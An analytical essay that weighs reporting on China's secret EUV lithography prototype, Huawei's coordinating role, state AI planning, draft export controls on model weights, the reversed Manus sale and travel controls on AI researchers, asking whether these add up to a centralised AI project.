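Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths can print smaller circuits. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV. A laser strikes molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into plasma at about 200,000 degrees, and mirrors focus the light the plasma gives off. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

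Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Some parts came from older ASML equipment, and the buyers sometimes used chains of intermediary companies to hide the final recipient.

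One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he had to call them by those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the recruits were building or that they were there.

Huawei coordinates companies and state research institutes across the country for the project, which involves thousands of engineers. It isolates its teams from one another so that they do not know what the others are working on, much as Groves did. Staff on its semiconductor teams often sleep on site during the working week, and those with more sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones. Another team of about 100 recent graduates dismantles and reassembles lithography parts while a camera films each desk, which also provides a record of how the parts fit together.

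The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercially available chips followed in 2019. The three to five years projected for the Chinese prototype are not directly comparable with ASML's 18, because a prototype can make a few working chips long before a factory can make them reliably and at a profit. The Chinese engineers also know that the method works, which ASML's did not know in 2001.

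### Two people and a few documents

Most of the Reuters account depends on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

| Claim | Evidence Reuters gives |
|---|---|
| The prototype exists and produces EUV light | Two unnamed people |
| The government's target is 2028 | The same two people |
| Recruits work under false names | One person familiar with a recruitment; another confirmed the false identity cards |
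| Huawei coordinates the work | The two people and a third |
| Huawei's chief executive briefs senior leaders | One person |
| The project belongs to a strategy that Ding Xuexiang runs | State media, for Ding's role in the strategy |
| Recruits from abroad were offered bonuses of 3 million yuan or more | Government policy documents |
| A former ASML light-source specialist now leads EUV research in Shanghai | Patent filings |

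The documents show that China recruits foreign-trained chip specialists and works on EUV light, but not that the Shenzhen laboratory exists. The two main sources could be well placed and still misjudge how close the machine is to making chips. Anyone who wants tighter export controls, or more money for the project, also has a reason to make it sound advanced. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities answered Reuters's questions. The sources themselves called the effort China's Manhattan Project, so the name is not independent evidence for their account.

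Later reports support parts of the story. At a press event on 29 September 2026, the Huawei executive Richard Yu said China was developing EUV equipment but gave no timetable, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*. His statement confirms a national effort, but not the laboratory, the false names or the 2028 target.

The evidence for Huawei's role is somewhat better. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei funds Chinese lithography suppliers and pushes their tools into SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes the company as a central organiser of the supply chain. Both articles concern deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older technology and a longer wavelength than EUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production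 reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China had begun producing its own advanced DUV machines by July. Huawei could organise the DUV suppliers without running a secret EUV laboratory, but this evidence makes its reported role in Shenzhen more believable.

Some Chinese EUV work is public. Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory, displayed an EUV light source at a fair in Shanghai in autumn 2026 and claims an output of more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the 125 to 150 watts of later ASML machines, which was still too little for mass production. The Shanghai specialist's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website.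 Someone who looked for missing papers, as Georgy Flerov did, might therefore find plenty of Chinese work on EUV but no sign of the Shenzhen laboratory.

If the account is right, the project easily meets the test for secrecy, because it had kept its existence, methods and people hidden, although the broader aim of making advanced chips at home was public. Its goal is testable, because a chip either works or does not. But the goal is not completely exclusive, because the graduates who dismantle parts also work on DUV machines.

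The evidence for centralised control is less complete. Reuters reports that the government runs the project, but names no director with powers like Groves's and gives no budget. The project also uses large bonuses to attract engineers, whereas the Chinese state could assign graduates to its bomb programme in the 1960s.

Making AI chips domestically is a long-term solution, but China also needs chips now. Exame's *China usa serviço de espionagem para obter chips de IA, diz NYT* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, has run a secret operation for at least two years to help companies obtain foreign AI chips, including by smuggling. A team reportedly answers directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. The account relies partly on foreign officials, whose governments want to stop the smuggling, but in April Chen called in a Party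 magazine for deeper efforts against technological blockades. If the report is accurate, the state secretly helps supply companies that otherwise compete with one another.

### Ding Xuexiang and the whole-nation system

The Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, five months after the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) confirms that the commission's director is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Party's top leadership body. iG's *Crise na Nvidia expõe dilema da China na corrida pelos chips* (2026) reports that Ding decides on large investments in technologies such as AI. But the commission publishes little about its work, so it is hard to tell how often he chooses between projects rather than approving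 what ministries have already agreed.

Ding is a senior leader, as was Zhou Enlai, who chaired the Central Special Commission of 1962 and could give orders to the ministries that the bomb programme needed. But Ding's commission covers all of science and technology, so it would not have a single goal even if his authority were as great as Zhou's.

Chinese leaders call their general approach the "new whole-nation system". Official histories give an older whole-nation system much of the credit for China's atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and first satellite. Under that older system, the state chose a few priorities and ordered ministries, factories, institutes and the army to serve them. Since the state owned nearly everything, it did not have to offer anyone a profit.

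The word "new" refers mainly to the role of the market. In September 2022 a Party commission under Xi Jinping adopted guidelines for the new system that combined government, market and society. The state still picks the technologies, but it expects companies to do much of the research, compete and find customers. A private company such as Huawei can therefore coordinate a state project and still sell phones. This is closer to Groves's use of DuPont than to China's use of ministries to build its bomb, although Huawei, unlike DuPont, hopes to use what the project makes.

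Officials borrow the language of the older programmes more readily than the way those programmes were organised. They praise the "spirit" of the bomb and satellite scientists, such as Qian Xuesen, by which they mean patriotism, self-reliance and willingness to work in obscurity. China's State Council reports that Ding told the country's leading scientists in July 2026 to use the new system to achieve self-reliance. Speeches like this show what the leaders admire, but they don't show that one office is in charge of every AI researcher.

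The Party's plans apply the system more forcefully to chips than to AI models. Its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for "extraordinary measures" to make decisive breakthroughs in six fields, including integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. For AI, they emphasise its use throughout the economy. The later plan for electronics manufacturing puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). "Full-chain" means every stage of production, from design software and materials to the finished chip.

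Xi has nevertheless urged a "whole-of-nation" approach to AI as well, according to TechRadar's (2026) report on his first meeting of the year with ministers. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) also describes China as using its national system to mobilise resources for AI. For AI models, this has so far mostly meant helping many companies build them and encouraging other industries to use them.

### Competing companies and published models

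DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Baidu and Xiaomi all develop large models and compete for researchers, customers and scarce chips. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted more than 6,600 companies in China's core AI industry in December 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*. Most of them do not train frontier models, so the total is a poor measure of competition at the frontier. The few leading developers do, however, have different owners, investors and products.

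Publishing weights suits companies that are trying to catch up. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that openness has won Chinese companies trust and users around the world, though it has lost them some revenue. The companies' technical reports leave out a lot, especially about training data, but a government that wanted to hide the models' capabilities would be unlikely to let developers publish the weights.

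The state's main plan for AI is the "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread the technology through the economy and public services. The fields listed in the government's guidelines, as translated by CSET, include science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods and governance. Eight government departments issued a plan for manufacturing in January 2026. It calls for factories to use three to five general-purpose models and for a secure supply of core AI technologies by 2027, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026). The industry ministry reported in December that more than 30% of large industrial enterprises were using AI.

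These plans have targets that officials can check, but they do not describe a single end state. A steelworks that uses AI to spot defects would count towards those targets without bringing anyone closer to AGI. It might even use money and computing power that could otherwise go to a programme to build AGI.

The state has more power over facilities. The official in charge of China's centrally owned companies told them in February to become key providers of AI computing infrastructure (China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026)). The State Council reports that Premier Li Qiang wanted better coordination of data, computing power and electricity. If private developers came to depend on state-owned data centres, officials could favour one project by giving it more computing time. Building the data centres is not evidence that officials have done this.

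China also has many chipmakers. More than ten of them adapted their products to run SenseTime's model SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release in November. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, presents this as progress towards closer coordination, but it also shows how fragmented the industry is. The Manhattan Project also pursued several methods at once, but a committee could drop the ones that failed. In China's chip industry, each company has its own product to sell, and no public body has been announced as responsible for choosing among them.

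The Chinese government already has some control over AI releases. Companies must go through official procedures before offering many AI services to the public, and they must follow strict rules on political content. A new draft would extend this control to models that companies send abroad.

### Weights on the export list

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited or restricted exports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), 23 of them involve AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

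For large models, the licence requirement would cover weights, source code and important training methods. ChinaTalk gives three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- the developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- the model ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use.

Accounts of the draft differ on the role of training data. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes restrictions on models that meet a threshold and were trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. ChinaTalk does not present training on important data as an extra condition. If it is one, the controls would be much narrower.

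Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the computing threshold. If the size of the largest run quadrupled each year, it would reach the threshold in about 14 months. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, already exceed the parameter threshold, so that threshold currently matters more. The top-ten threshold is the vaguest because rankings disagree and the draft does not choose one.

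The Ministry of Commerce says it wants to keep open-source AI. The proposed export controls would exempt technology that companies have already published and make open-source development eligible for automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and APIs, as *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains. By contrast, the American order against Claude Fable 5 blocked foreigners from using a model whose weights had never left the company.

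A company must register even to get an automatic licence. If the final rules apply to new open-weight releases, officials would learn about a powerful model before foreigners could download it, and could later make approval harder. ChinaTalk suggests that companies now have a reason to release large models before the rules are final. An unusual increase in Chinese releases in late 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of a more open policy.

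Officials call the revision routine and deny that it targets any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times, called it "more than routine maintenance" because it covered industries where China has a growing advantage. The solar and biomedical entries support his point and also make it less likely that the whole draft is preparation for a secret AI project.

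The outright bans are more relevant to secrecy. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would cover the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Governments everywhere want to protect such systems. The bans show that Chinese officials expect to have models they will not share, but they do not show whether those models are powerful or whether one authority is building them.

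### How Beijing undid the Manus sale

Manus develops AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. The company began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for about $2 billion.

The Ministry of Commerce reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, then led a security review. Beijing ordered Meta to reverse the purchase. During the investigation, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Beijing later moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

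By the time of the order, Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and its buyer, Meta, was American, so moving abroad evidently did not free the company from Chinese control. The founders were in China, which gave the authorities leverage they would not have had if all the staff had left. But if Manus's engineers had already explained their methods to Meta's, Meta would still know them after the sale was reversed.

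The October draft would make a similar intervention simpler, because officials would not have to rely on their power to review investments. Under the interim system, a company must register before it gives a foreign entity ownership or control of a listed technology. In ChinaTalk's view, this effectively turns the Manus decision into a general rule, under which a company that moved abroad would still need an export licence for such a transfer.

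Beijing used its power in this case to stop a sale. It did not tell Manus which agent to build next or merge the company with a Chinese rival. The government can evidently veto a major business decision at a private AI company, as Washington did when it stopped foreigners from using Fable 5, but Groves and Beria had powers beyond a veto.

### Who needs permission to leave

Some engineers at private AI companies have had to report foreign travel to the authorities for some time, though they did not necessarily need approval. These controls became stricter in 2025 and 2026.

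| Date | Measure | People affected | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Advice to avoid visiting the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | A Wall Street Journal report |
| Reported in May 2026 | Official approval before foreign travel | Selected AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
| In force from 15 September 2026 | Exit bans on several grounds, including risks to technological security | Chinese citizens in general | Published State Council rules |
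| Reported on 28 September 2026 | Official approval for relatives' travel, even for short trips | Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |

The approvals and the exit bans are separate controls. Someone on the approval list has to ask before each trip and may be allowed to go, whereas an exit ban stops a person from leaving. Most of what outsiders know about the approvals comes from unnamed people speaking to one news agency, and the industry ministry did not respond to the agency's questions. The government has, however, published the exit-ban rules.

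The list of people who need approval appears to be short but flexible. Officials have long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent professors and managers of state companies, and state companies often hold their senior executives' passports. Extending such controls to private companies is unusual. The family rule affects people who may know nothing about AI, but the older restrictions affect families in a similar way, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times of Singapore. Requiring spouses to get permission makes it harder for executives to emigrate quietly, because the family cannot simply leave on holiday and stay abroad.

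The published rules allow exit bans on citizens who break regulations on technology imports and exports. They also allow the authorities to stop people who have engaged in illegal activities abroad from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the authorities could define these offences vaguely, and that only actual cases will show outsiders how the power is used (The New Indian Express).

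If China's technology-export list covers model weights and training methods, a researcher who shares them abroad without a licence may have broken the export regulations and could then face an exit ban. The government could therefore use the export and exit-ban rules together, even if different officials wrote them for different reasons.

### Why Beijing might want to keep people at home

The controls could be preparation for a central AI project. A government that wanted to bring its best researchers together would first need to identify them and stop them from leaving. Officials reportedly decide who is subject to the controls by their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer, and a government might choose recruits for a central project the same way. China has treated nuclear scientists similarly.

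Besides keeping researchers in China, a central AI project would have to move them to a common employer, or at least give them common orders, and would probably need to pool their chips. The reported controls apply to trips abroad and leave researchers free to change jobs within China, as Luo Fuli did when she moved from DeepSeek to Xiaomi. The companies whose staff are covered are still rivals. The controls also cover start-up founders, who would be odd recruits for a central project if the government wanted them to keep running their companies. The controls would be useful to such a project, but they are weak evidence that anyone has started one.

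Protecting trade secrets explains more of the pattern. Bloomberg's sources say that preventing technology leaks is an important aim, and officials reportedly grew more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus. It also fits that the family rule was extended to both the AI and chip industries, since a chip executive's knowledge is valuable abroad for the same reason as an AI researcher's.

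Chinese companies that publish their models' weights usually still keep their training data, training code and failed experiments secret. A researcher who moves abroad could tell a rival which experiments not to repeat, so keeping researchers at home can make sense even for these companies. Officials may also fear that an executive will be arrested abroad, as Huawei's finance chief was in Canada in 2018 at the request of the United States.

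A general tightening of exit controls better explains the September rules, which apply to citizens in every occupation and cover matters unrelated to AI, such as criminal investigations. Officials who wanted only to keep AI researchers in the country could have used the existing approval list without issuing a public regulation. However, general tightening does not explain the separate list for people in AI and chips that Bloomberg's sources describe.

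On present evidence, the approvals look mainly like protection of trade secrets, and the exit-ban rules mainly like a wider policy that officials can also apply to AI. A central project remains possible, since a government could begin one without changing either set of controls. It would become much more likely if leading researchers from several companies moved to the same state institute, or if officials began taking chips from some developers and giving them to one. A fall in foreign travel alone would fit all three explanations.

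### After Trump and Xi met

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They pledged greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither leader announced a change to the travel controls, as far as published accounts show.

The following day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This appears to be broader than Joe Biden and Xi's agreement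 in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would not require either country to disclose its military models.

In the same month, the United States announced that data centres would need a licence to rent Chinese clients computing power above a certain threshold, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Many Chinese companies had been renting computers in South-east Asia because they could not buy the best chips. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called this the "darkest hour" for China's AI models in an online post that circulated widely before it disappeared.

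Scarcer chips would give Beijing a stronger reason to decide which companies get them, which it has not publicly done. Scarcity also makes the Shenzhen machine more important. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors they expect Chinese AI laboratories to rely increasingly on domestic chips, and Chinese factories will struggle to match the most advanced foreign chips without EUV machines.
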